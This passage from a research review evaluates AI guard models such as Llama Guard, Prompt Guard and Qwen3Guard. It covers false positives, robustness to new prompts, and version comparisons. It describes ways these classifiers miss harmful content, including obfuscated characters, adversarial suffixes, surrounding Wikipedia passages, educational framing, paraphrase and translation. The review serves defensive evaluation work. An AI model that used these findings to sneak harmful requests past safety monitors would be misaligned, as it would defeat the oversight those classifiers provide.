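| Prompt Guard 2 | 32.4% | 15.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 48.4% | 18.0% | 22.2% |

The DeBERTa model that Shire and Kim trained flagged 38.3% of harmless security prompts but only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, so the higher rate reflects the security prompts' subject and wording, not a tendency to flag everything. A simple list of suspicious phrases and patterns flagged 22.9% of the security prompts, even though it caught only 3.5% of attacks in the main test. These prompts are readable, so their perplexity need not be high. The trained detectors may be reacting to words typical of attacks, as Granite Guardian seemed to do in Lek and colleagues' test.

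The detectors produce false positives on different kinds of prompts. Llama Guard flagged 23.7% of the prompts from public collections and 9.7% of those written for the test. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 10.2% of the public prompts and 22.3% of the written ones, and the ProtectAI model flagged 8.3% and 41.0%. Some of Llama Guard's flags may be correct under Meta's hazard list, because the researchers checked a sample of the prompts only for injections, and many of the public prompts come from real conversations with chat models.

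Changing the format roughly doubled the share of harmless prompts that DeBERTa and Prompt Guard 2 flagged, but raised Llama Guard's share by only about four percentage points. DeBERTa's rate was highest, at 91.8%, for prompts with the opening that resembles a system prompt. Whether those flags are mistakes is debatable, since such an opening could make a harmless prompt look like an injection to a person too. But DeBERTa also flagged 71.9% of the prompts in JSON, an ordinary format for exchanging text between programs.

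The obfuscation results need more caution. The three detectors that Shire and Kim trained had seen the same kinds of obfuscation during training, so their high detection rates do not show how they would handle a new kind. Llama Guard detected 48.4% of the obfuscated attacks, compared with 42.0% of all attacks in the main test, while Prompt Guard 2 detected 32.4% of the obfuscated attacks, compared with 36.9% of all attacks. The test does not compare clean and obfuscated copies of the same attacks, so these differences may come from the selection of attacks.

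The obfuscation test contains no harmless prompts, so a detector that flagged every text with odd characters would score 100%. That detector would also flag a harmless message with digits in place of letters. The high detection rates therefore don't show whether the detectors recognize the attacks or only the obfuscation.

Shire and Kim tried to reduce false positives by adding 419 harmless security prompts to the training data. DeBERTa's false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts written for the test, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on those from public collections. The added prompts were much more similar to the ones written for the test. By analogy, training a guard model on one kind of harmless garbled text might not prevent false positives on another.

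Changing the threshold did not solve the problem either. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32.1% of the harmless security prompts a score of 0.9 or more. The lowest average false positive rate on the public prompts was 22.6% among thresholds that kept its F1 score on the main test at 0.95 or above.

### Llama Guard on harmless nonsense

A direct test would give Llama Guard many meaningless strings that contain no request and count how many it flags. None of the studies described here did this, though others may have. Liu and colleagues tested only a blank prompt and a few single-word prompts this way. Their false positive rates for Llama Guard 3, between 2.4% and 9.2% on five public sets of prompts, come from readable text.

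There is a similar gap in the evidence on harmless text with accidental damage. The Polish study of typing and scanning errors included 200 harmless texts, but its F1 scores combine false positives with misses, so they don't show how often guard models wrongly flagged those texts.

The closest available test used GPT-5.1 rather than Llama Guard. Leong added suffixes optimised against DeBERTa to 20 harmless prompts, and GPT-5.1 flagged none of them. With so few prompts, the true false positive rate could still be around 15%. GPT-5.1 is also much more capable than Llama Guard, and each prompt still contained a readable request for it to assess. A string with no readable part might produce a different result.

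## Fluent text that is unfamiliar to a guard model

A readable prompt can also be unfamiliar to a guard model, meaning that it differs from the labelled examples the model was fine-tuned on. Such a prompt can still have low perplexity, because perplexity is computed with a general language model trained on much broader data.

The harmless question "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" shows what can be new:

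| What is new | Harmless example |
|---|---|
| Wording | "By what method may one free a carpet of red wine?" |
| Context | The plain question, placed after five encyclopaedia paragraphs about wine |
| Kind of request | Software acting for the user proposes to order a carpet cleaner, and the guard model must judge that action |

Many developers don't publish their training data, so researchers can rarely check whether a text is unfamiliar to a guard model. Some researchers write new prompts and assume that no model has seen them. Others change the wording or context of a request and compare the guard model's verdicts on the two versions, which gives cleaner evidence because the original request serves as a control.

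### Ten guard models on new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 attack categories. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks and ordinary questions, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Most of the new prompts present a request as professional work, 47 as research and 28 as business. The rest include appeals to sympathy, orders to ignore instructions and questions on the border between harmless and harmful.

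All nine models with published figures were less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but got 33.8% of the new ones right. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points. Young suggests that some models are overfitted to public benchmarks, perhaps because their training data contained the benchmark prompts.

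Part of the gap arises because a larger share of the public prompts is harmless (about 500 of 1,300, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones). A guard model that always answered "safe" would get 38% of the public prompts right and 7% of the new ones, a gap of more than 30 points without any overfitting.

Young's totals allow a rough estimate for the harmful prompts alone. The last two columns assume that each model did as well on the ten harmless new prompts as on the other harmless ones:

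| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts flagged (estimate) | Harmful new prompts flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

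The gap for Llama Guard 3 8B shrinks from 26 points to about 3, and the gap for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B shrinks to about 2. Both models missed at least half of the harmful prompts in both groups, so their small gaps are not a sign of robustness. The gaps for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard remain large, so the mix of prompts cannot explain them.

### Overfitting or harder prompts

The new prompts may be harder to classify. The public harmful requests in Young's examples are blunt, such as an order to write a phishing email. The new ones often give a plausible reason for asking, and several look harmless. One of the border cases asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, which is ordinary safety advice. Young reports a false negative rate for this category, so the study apparently counts a "safe" verdict on these prompts as a mistake. Another new prompt asks for a refund after the return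 period because the customer's grandmother has died, a request that none of Llama Guard's standard hazard categories covers.

The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that they applied the same standard, but not that this standard matches the policies the guard models were trained on. Some of the recorded misses are therefore disagreements about the policy.

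Difficulty also varies widely among public prompts. Across all ten models, 8% to 24% of harmful JailbreakBench prompts passed as safe, depending on the category, compared with 46% of the jailbreaks that people had shared online. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 8B has an F1 score of 99% on HarmBench and 54% on ToxicChat, both public benchmarks. Lek and colleagues report 91% for Qwen3Guard-8B on XSTest and 69% on ToxicChat. Scores can therefore differ by 20 to 45 points when every prompt is public.

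If the new prompts are hard for every model, the models with the highest public scores should drop the most. The estimates fit this pattern: detection ranges from 22% to 91% on harmful public prompts but only from 19% to 48% on the new ones, so a model's gap depends mostly on its public score. Qwen3Guard scored higher than WildGuard on the public prompts but lower on the new ones, as expected if it were more overfitted. But with 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, roughly the size of the difference between the two models.

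Young accepts that the results cannot prove contamination. A better test would use newly written requests that are as blunt as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard still flagged about 90% of them, the professional framing would explain the drop. If it flagged far fewer, overfitting would be the more likely cause.

*GuardNet* (2026) makes a similar claim about memorisation. A ProtectAI detector had an F1 score of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, the JailbreakBench collection. *GuardNet* treats JBB-Behaviors as unseen, although Young treats it as public. However, the score of zero is poor evidence of memorisation, because the detector looks for prompt injections and JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests.

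### New kinds of request

*Poly-Guard* (2025) finds that guard models perform very differently across risk categories, and attributes this to some categories being under-represented in development. Precision was consistently much higher than recall, so the models missed harmful text more often than they flagged harmless text. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), Mo, Wen and colleagues built a benchmark of 32,460 samples with human labels in 15 unsafe categories. They argue that different threats need different decision boundaries, which are hard to combine in a single model. If they are right, adding training examples of a neglected category could make a model's verdicts on another category worse.

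Agents are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, and their actions differ even more from chat messages. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested Llama Guard 4 on a set of 24 agent scenarios, and it scored 50%. With so few scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The paper attributes the score to the model's training on harmful content, such as toxic text, instead of harmful actions. A command that deletes a database contains no offensive words, and whether it is harmful depends on whose database it is.

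### Changing the instruction template

Part of a guard model's input comes from the operator, not the user. Young ran five of the models on all 1,445 prompts with seven instruction templates, including those of other guard models and a minimal generic one:

| Guard model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8% | 86.8% | 1.0 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.1% | 82.3% | 1.2 |
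| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.1% | 62.4% | 3.3 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 54.3% | 61.1% | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 48.6% | 69.3% | 20.7 |

ShieldGemma-2B did worst with the generic template and best with one for Prompt Guard. Its own template gave 63.2% accuracy, so a model's native template is not always the best. A range in accuracy can also understate how many verdicts changed. If a new template corrected 100 wrong verdicts and made 100 correct ones wrong, accuracy would stay the same.

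Qwen3Guard had the smallest range across templates but the largest gap between public and new prompts. This contradicts Young's proposal that stability across templates could indicate how well a model handles new prompts.

Two models sometimes answered the prompt as a chat model would instead of giving a verdict. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of cases and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. In one example, Nemotron answered a prompt about return policies as a customer service agent. Young read the verdicts from the generated text, so these answers could not count as correct classifications. Software that compares only the scores for the two labels would still obtain a verdict score in such cases, but that score might mean little.

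### Retrieved documents around a query

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested a common change of context, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. A guard model that checks the full prompt therefore receives long informational passages along with the question.

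The researchers took 6,795 harmful queries from seven collections and added to each the five Wikipedia passages that ranked highest in a keyword search. They tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, with classification instructions. All five models received a list of 16 hazard categories that differs from Meta's standard list, which may have made the task less familiar to the Llama Guard models.

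Adding the documents changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, ranging from 3% to 24% across models. Every query was harmful, so any change from "unsafe" to "safe" was a mistake, and 72% of the changes were of this kind. The average miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4's verdicts changed most often, in 24% of cases, and about 90% of those changes were to "safe", so roughly one in five harmful queries passed only because of the added text.

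She and her colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless queries chosen because they look dangerous. The verdicts changed in about 14% of cases, but this time only a third of the changes were mistakes, because the documents again tended to move verdicts towards "safe". Llama Guard 4 changed the fewest verdicts on these queries.

If added documents push verdicts towards "safe", that could explain why the same model was the least stable on harmful queries and the most stable on harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose that adding documents turns a quarter of a model's "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" and changes nothing else. If the model flags 900 of 1,000 harmful queries, 225 verdicts change. If it flags 100 of 1,000 harmless queries, only 25 change, because the other 900 are already "safe". She and colleagues propose this bias towards "safe" for guard models in general, not specifically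 for Llama Guard 4. If it does apply to Llama Guard 4, the model's low rate of changed verdicts on harmless queries would not show that it ignores the documents.

The researchers suggest two causes. Guard models may associate informational text with safe content, or they may default to "safe" when a long context makes them uncertain. Llama Guard 4's results are compatible with both. On harmful queries, 55% of its verdict changes were mistakes with one document and 95% were mistakes with ten. Random Wikipedia passages changed its verdicts more often than relevant ones, although the reverse was true for Llama Guard 3 and both GPT-oss models.

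Documents also changed an average of 8.4% of verdicts on replies. Llama Guard 4's verdicts on replies were the most stable of the three Llama Guard models. The direction of the changes was also more mixed. In a hand-labelled sample of 200 changes, 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe", and 63.5% replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one.

Simple remedies helped little. When GPT-oss-120B reasoned more before giving its verdict, its rate of verdict changes fell by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 on replies. Telling the models to ignore retrieved passages reduced verdict changes on queries for three of the five models, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were mistakes.

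Other kinds of surrounding text can change the verdict in either direction. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), putting the same replies in an educational frame changed 34 of Llama Guard 4's verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe" and one from "safe" to "unsafe". Adding a moralising ending changed 16 to "unsafe" and none to "safe". When Lek and colleagues surrounded a harmful phrase with harmless filler, several guard models did much worse if the phrase came early in a long text. A stable verdict on a bare request is therefore weak evidence of how a guard model will judge the same request inside a document.

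### Replies with the same meaning

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, reworded the text that the guard model judges. They had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, rephrase replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech. The same model then removed paraphrases that it judged to have a different meaning, and six guard models scored the rest. The figures below are verdict scores, converted from the paper's safety scores, which give the probability of "safe".

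In one study's opening example, the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" had a verdict score of 0.02, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" had 0.59. A threshold of 0.5 would block only the second refusal. Its higher score may come from the word "unsafe", although the study did not test this.

The main measure is the share of replies for which at least one paraphrase falls on the other side of the threshold. The table divides the replies by their original verdict score:

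| Guard model | 0.75 or more | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.25 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Paraphrasing almost never changed the verdict on replies that the models had confidently passed, but it did for many that they had confidently flagged. That second group was probably small, since the reported figures include round numbers such as 50.0% and 75.0%. The measure also rises with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase independently had a 5% chance of changing the verdict, about 40% of replies would have at least one changed verdict after ten paraphrases.

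Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos checked their filter on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. At its basic setting, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met their standard for the same meaning. In one of their examples, rewriting "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access" lowered Llama Guard 3 8B's verdict score from 0.79 to 0.10. The new sentence would let authorised people in, so the score could reasonably change, but hardly by this much.

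To avoid this problem, they also checked two sets of paraphrases by hand, one of refusals and one of expressions of agreement. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the average verdict score of every refusal stayed below 0.05. But an average over many conversations can hide large changes in individual ones. "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" averaged 0.02, yet after at least one prompt its score differed by 0.99 from that of the original refusal.

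### Training for consistent verdicts

Pinneri and Louizos then fine-tuned the guard models to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score. The method needs no human labels. For a reply with n paraphrases, it computes one target score t and minimises the average distance from it:

L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − t|

Here pᵢ is the model's score for paraphrase i. The choice of target matters because a model could satisfy this formula by answering "safe" every time. Suppose the model scores five paraphrases at 0.05, 0.20, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and flags the last three. Using the mean score of 0.47 as the target would train the model to pass all five.

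To solve this, the researchers check whether the scores have a long tail on one side. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the target moves to the upper quartile of the verdict scores, which is 0.70 in the example. If a few look much more dangerous, it moves to the lower quartile. If the scores are balanced, the target is slightly above the middle, on the cautious side.

This training reduced the rate of changed verdicts from 44.5% to 24.7% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 27.9% to 9.1% for Granite Guardian 8B. These rates are averages over the three groups in the table, with each group weighted equally regardless of size. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a public set of labelled replies, rose by one to three points for five of the six models and barely changed for the other. Training towards the mean often reduced the changes even more, but it made the models less accurate and more likely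 to answer "safe", so consistency alone is a poor measure of a guard model.

The models also classified paraphrases in styles absent from the training, including legal language and pirate talk. Before training, these styles changed confident "safe" verdicts much more often than ordinary paraphrases did. For Granite Guardian 2B, the rate was 49%, compared with 0.77% for ordinary paraphrases. After training, verdicts on confidently flagged replies changed less often for all six models, but verdicts on confidently passed replies changed more often for three. For Llama Guard 3 8B, one of those three, the rate rose from 6.5% to 10.0%.

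The effect on calibration was mixed too. The expected calibration error of Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 25.6 to 18.3 points, but Granite Guardian 8B's rose from 8.7 to 12.7.

### Rewording compared with translation

A newer study, *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), found much less sensitivity to wording. The researchers tested 19 models as guards for agents. At each step, a guard reads the user's request and the agent's work so far, then classifies the next action as safe or unsafe. The researchers changed only the request, by rewording or translating it.

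They also included a placebo that changed only spaces. One general-purpose model, gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7% of its verdicts under the placebo. Without that baseline, anyone testing paraphrases would have attributed those changes to wording. Pinneri and Louizos had no comparable control.

Rewording the request in English, including by adding typing errors, changed the verdicts of general-purpose models at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the placebo did. Translation had a larger effect. Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, it changed verdicts more often than the placebo by an average of 1.5 points for French and 4.4 for Amharic. In one of the extreme cases, TS-Guard, a model built to check agents, blocked 92% of the steps in a task instead of 12% after the request, for a hotel recommendation in Paris, was translated into Turkish.

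The two studies are compatible, because Pinneri and Louizos reworded the text being judged, while this test changed only the request and kept the action fixed. A guard may be able to judge the action without the request. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate model in the test, gave the same verdicts on all 3,660 comparisons when the researchers removed the request. The small effect of rewording English requests therefore does not show that guard models are stable when the harmful content itself is reworded.

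None of these studies measured perplexity, but a perplexity filter would probably miss most of the cases in English. Wikipedia passages are easy for a language model to predict, so adding them would usually lower the perplexity of the whole prompt. Checking the prompt in windows would not help, because no part of it is garbled. "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" is just as ordinary, but it changed Llama Guard 3 8B's score by as much as 0.98.

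## How Llama Guard versions and sizes compare

Retrieved documents changed more verdicts on harmful queries for Llama Guard 4 than for Llama Guard 2 or 3, although Llama Guard 4 is the newest and largest of the three. A newer or larger guard model might still handle other kinds of unusual input better. The evidence is hard to interpret because Meta changed several things at once with each release.

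### The Llama Guard family

| Model | Released | Base model | Tokenizer | Hazard categories | Languages | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 | 6 | English | Text |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 | 11 | English | Text |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 | 14 | Eight | Text |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | September 2024 | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 | 13 | Eight | Text |
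| Llama Guard 3 Vision | September 2024 | Llama 3.2 11B | Llama 3 | 13 | English | Text with one image |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, cut down to 12B | Llama 4 | 14 | Eight | Text, with or without images |

The eight languages are English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025) says Llama Guard 4 appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on April 29, 2025. As of October 2026, there seems to be no Llama Guard 5.

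Meta also changed the training data. For Llama Guard 2, it relabelled the original training set under the longer category list and added hard examples by having Llama 2 70B write a different policy that reversed the correct label. For Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta added conversations in other languages, examples of tool use, and harmless prompts that chat models tend to refuse.

Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, not by enlarging Llama Guard 3. Scout is a mixture of experts, meaning that some of its layers contain many parallel blocks and each token passes through only a few of them. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, each of these layers had one shared block and 16 others. Meta kept only the shared block, then fine-tuned the resulting model without further general training. The remaining 12 billion parameters may hold less knowledge than those of a 12-billion-parameter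 model trained from scratch. They also have to handle images, which appear in about a quarter of the fine-tuning data.

### Meta's own tests

Meta compared each new version with an older one on internal test sets. The last two rows include figures calculated from the differences that Meta published:

| Older and newer model | Text | F1, older | F1, newer | False positive rate, older | False positive rate, newer |
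|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Llama Guard 2 | English | 0.665 | 0.915 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 8B | English replies | 0.877 | 0.939 | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, Llama Guard 4 | English replies | 0.53 | 0.61 | 14% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, Llama Guard 4 | Replies in seven other languages | 0.51 | 0.51 | 4% | 3% |

The newer model did at least as well as the older one in every row, but scores from different rows are not directly comparable. Llama Guard 3 8B has an F1 score of 0.939 in one test and about 0.53 in the next. For the later test, Meta weighted each hazard category equally when averaging the results, so rare and difficult categories counted as much as common ones.

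The largest improvement, from Llama Guard to Llama Guard 2, is partly due to the choice of test. Meta acknowledges that the original model scored lower because the test covered 11 categories and the model had learned only six. The area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on a threshold, rose from 0.854 to 0.974, a much smaller change than in the F1 score. Some of the older model's misses at the 0.5 threshold therefore probably occurred because its scores were too low overall, not because it couldn't tell harmful text from harmless text.

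Outside English, Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 43%, two points lower than Llama Guard 3. Meta says the new model matches or exceeds Llama Guard 3 overall, which fits the table. These results don't measure how either model handles garbled or altered text.

### Perplexities measured with guard models

A 2024 paper on attacks reported the average perplexity that four guard models gave to the same plain requests: 33 for the original Llama Guard, 42 for Llama Guard 2, 106 for Llama Guard 3 and 45 for WildGuard. These numbers can't be used to rank the models by how easily unusual text confuses them, because they don't include the models' verdicts.

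The average for Llama Guard 3 is also unstable, because the spread of its values is larger than the average, which means that some requests had very high values. If 98 of 100 requests had a perplexity of 42 and the other two had 3,242, the mean would be 106 and the standard deviation about 450, even though the model predicted nearly all the requests as well as Llama Guard 2 did.

Different tokenizers affect some of the comparisons. Llama 3's vocabulary is about four times as large as Llama 2's, which tends to raise perplexity and could explain the difference between 33 and 42. WildGuard, a fine-tuned Mistral model, uses another tokenizer.

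Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 share a tokenizer, so tokenization cannot explain the gap between them. A few extreme values could explain it, as could differences in base model or fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains the model to predict only the verdict word, so its predictions for the words of a prompt can drift.

These perplexities are a poor guide to how accurate a guard model's verdicts are. Llama Guard 2 and WildGuard had almost the same perplexity on plain requests (42 and 45), but their F1 scores on the adversarial prompts in the test set of *WildGuard* (2024) were 46.1% and 85.5%.

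### Fifteen guard models on altered Russian text

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tested three Llama Guard models on ordinary and altered requests in Russian, which Meta does not list as a supported language. The paper introduces their own guard model, also called HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which has 0.6 billion parameters. They also wrote the Russian test set and used it while developing the model.

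The altered part of the test uses 345 harmful requests and 450 harmless ones on related topics, such as drugs and pharmacology. The researchers changed each request in eight ways, including random capitals, inserted symbols, Latin letters in place of Cyrillic ones, and informal rewording. The clean part has the same harmful requests but 4,234 harmless ones.

In the table, the miss rate is the share of harmful requests that a model passes, and the F1 score is for the label "unsafe". Balanced accuracy is calculated here from the two error rates, as the average of the share of harmless requests passed and the share of harmful requests flagged. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

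| Model | Requests | F1 | False positive rate | Miss rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Clean | 0.48 | 9% | 32% | 79.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Clean | 0.61 | 2% | 43% | 77.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Clean | 0.49 | 7% | 38% | 77.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Altered | 0.77 | 13% | 27% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Altered | 0.72 | 8% | 38% | 77% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Altered | 0.78 | 24% | 16% | 80% |

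All three F1 scores are higher on the altered requests, mainly because 43% of those requests are harmful, compared with 7.5% of the clean ones, and a larger share of harmful requests raises precision. For Llama Guard 4, the published rates imply that precision rose from about 42% to 73%, even though its false positive rate more than tripled.

The miss rates are easier to compare, since the altered harmful requests were made from the clean ones. All three Llama Guard models missed fewer harmful requests after alteration, while the other 12 guard models all missed more. Llama Guard 4's miss rate changed the most, falling from 38% to 16%.

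The false positive rates also rose, so the alterations may have made the Llama Guard models more likely to flag any request. Part of the increase probably comes from the choice of harmless requests to alter, which are closer in topic to the harmful ones. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 1.6% of all the clean harmless requests, but 5.3% of those that the researchers later altered and 13.9% of the same requests after alteration. The paper does not give this breakdown for Llama Guard.

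Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama Guard 4 perform very differently on altered text. Out of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless altered requests, Llama Guard 3 8B would miss 380 harmful requests and wrongly flag 80 harmless ones, while Llama Guard 4 would miss 160 and wrongly flag 240. Llama Guard 4 makes fewer errors in total, but its false flags would make it hard to use on a service where nearly all traffic is harmless.

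The balanced accuracies differ by at most three points within each part of the test. The three models may therefore separate harmful from harmless requests about equally well, and differ mainly in how often they label a request "unsafe". Plotting the error rates at many thresholds would show whether this is true, but Oblakov and colleagues tested each model only with its standard verdict.

### Where the newer or larger model does worse

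Oblakov and colleagues used other tests, some in English. The table includes prompts from two public collections, ToxicChat and NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0. S-Eval, another public collection, has a set of direct harmful requests and a set of attacks.

| Test | Measure | Llama Guard 3 1B | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | F1 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| ToxicChat | F1 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
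| Russian replies | F1 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| English prompt injections | Recall | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Russian prompt injections | Recall | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| S-Eval, direct requests | Recall | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| S-Eval, attacks | Recall | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Llama Guard 4 scored lower than Llama Guard 3 8B on six of these seven tests. It also scored lower on clean Russian requests and on replies from Aegis 2.0. It scored higher only on the altered Russian requests and the S-Eval attacks.

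The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, had higher recall than the 8-billion-parameter model on three of the seven tests. Those three contain no harmless text, so they don't measure false positives, and a model that flagged everything would have a recall of 1.00 on each. On the Russian requests, the 1-billion-parameter model flagged more of the harmless text than the 8-billion-parameter model, so its higher recall may come from a greater tendency to answer "unsafe".

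Some recorded misses may also be correct classifications under Meta's policy. A prompt injection is not necessarily unsafe under Llama Guard's hazard categories, but the instructions for HiveTraceGuard-Pro count injections, jailbreaks and obscene language as unsafe. The results for Russian replies also call for caution because Oblakov and colleagues presented each reply on its own, as if a user had written it, and only 61 of 945 replies were harmful.

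The test's origin gives HiveTraceGuard-Pro an advantage. At least 27% of the Russian prompt injections overlap with that model's training data, and nobody outside the team has reproduced the comparison. These problems matter less when comparing Llama Guard models with each other, since the researchers had no evident reason to favour one of them. They ran each model once, using its published instruction template.

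### GuardSet-X on versions

*GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also circulated as *Poly-Guard*, compared 19 guard models on more than 100,000 examples. The researchers collected over 150 policies, such as platform rules, laws and professional codes, and had language models write examples that break a rule and harmless examples on the same topic.

Kang and colleagues compared versions of Llama Guard on examples based on Instagram's rules. The average F1 score rose from 29.4% for the first Llama Guard to 60.5% for Llama Guard 4. The score for misinformation rose from 4.5% to 69.2%, while the score for hate speech peaked at 77.7% with Llama Guard 3 and fell to 73.4% with Llama Guard 4. They conclude that newer versions cover more risks but do not always improve on common ones.

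Instagram belongs to Meta, so its rules may be unusually close to the policy that Llama Guard learned. The same study's results in other domains look quite different (F1 scores, in percent):

| Domain | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, messaging | 33.1 | 49.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 |
| Finance | 23.7 | 64.6 | 49.6 | 58.5 |
| Code generation | 28.3 | 51.0 | 13.8 | 39.0 |
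| Cybersecurity | 61.9 | 88.0 | 81.6 | 83.5 |
| EU data protection law | 16.1 | 64.4 | 32.7 | 6.0 |
| EU AI Act | 13.0 | 47.8 | 37.0 | 5.3 |

Outside social media, Llama Guard 2 had the highest score of the four models in every domain the study reports. In finance, however, its F1 score of 64.6% was below the 66.7% that a model would get by flagging everything, since half of the examples are harmful. That score and its recall of 82.8% imply that only about 53% of the examples it flagged were harmful. Its lead in code generation is more convincing, because the published figures imply that about 87% of the examples it flagged there were harmful.

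Llama Guard 4's scores of 5% and 6% on European law are probably due to its category list. A text can break a rule about automated decisions or the handling of personal data without falling under any of Meta's hazard categories.

### GuardSet-X on size and attacks

Kang and colleagues also argue that larger guard models are not always better. Their main example is Llama Guard 3, whose 1-billion-parameter version had an average F1 score of 48.5%, compared with 42.3% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

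The smaller model's advantage here is an artefact of the measure. In every domain, its recall and F1 score imply a precision between 48% and 50%. Half of the examples are harmful, so a coin toss would have about the same precision, and its F1 score of 50% would be slightly above the smaller model's average. The larger model was more selective. In cybersecurity, nearly everything it flagged was harmful, and it caught 69.8% of the harmful examples.

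The same 1-billion-parameter model did much better than chance on the Russian requests, which makes its results in GuardSet-X puzzling. The matched harmless examples may have been too similar to the harmful ones for the model to tell them apart, or the setup may have had a fault, such as a wrong template.

The researchers then tested robustness by adding text to harmful examples and refining it automatically. They tested the five guard models they considered most advanced, none of which is a Llama Guard model, and used only examples that all five had previously flagged. Under attack, Granite Guardian 5B missed 92.8% of the examples, MDJudge 2 77.6%, Aegis Defensive 67.7%, LLM Guard 64.5% and WildGuard 19.8%.

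LLM Guard runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is almost certainly far larger than the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard, so size alone did not determine the ranking. WildGuard's training on adversarial prompts could explain its lead, but so could a stronger tendency to flag, since a model that flagged everything would resist every attack in this test. On social media messages, WildGuard's published scores imply that it flagged about 39% of harmless examples, compared with about 23% for Granite Guardian 5B.

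### Are newer versions more robust?

One possible reason for a newer version to do better is that it starts from a better language model. *WildGuard* contains a useful test of this idea, because its authors trained the same guard model on six different base models. Two of these are the base models of Llama Guard and Llama Guard 2:

| Guard model | Base model | F1 on adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
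| Llama Guard | Llama 2 7B | 32.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3 8B | 46.1% |
| WildGuard's training data | Llama 2 7B | 85.5% |
| WildGuard's training data | Llama 3 8B | 84.2% |

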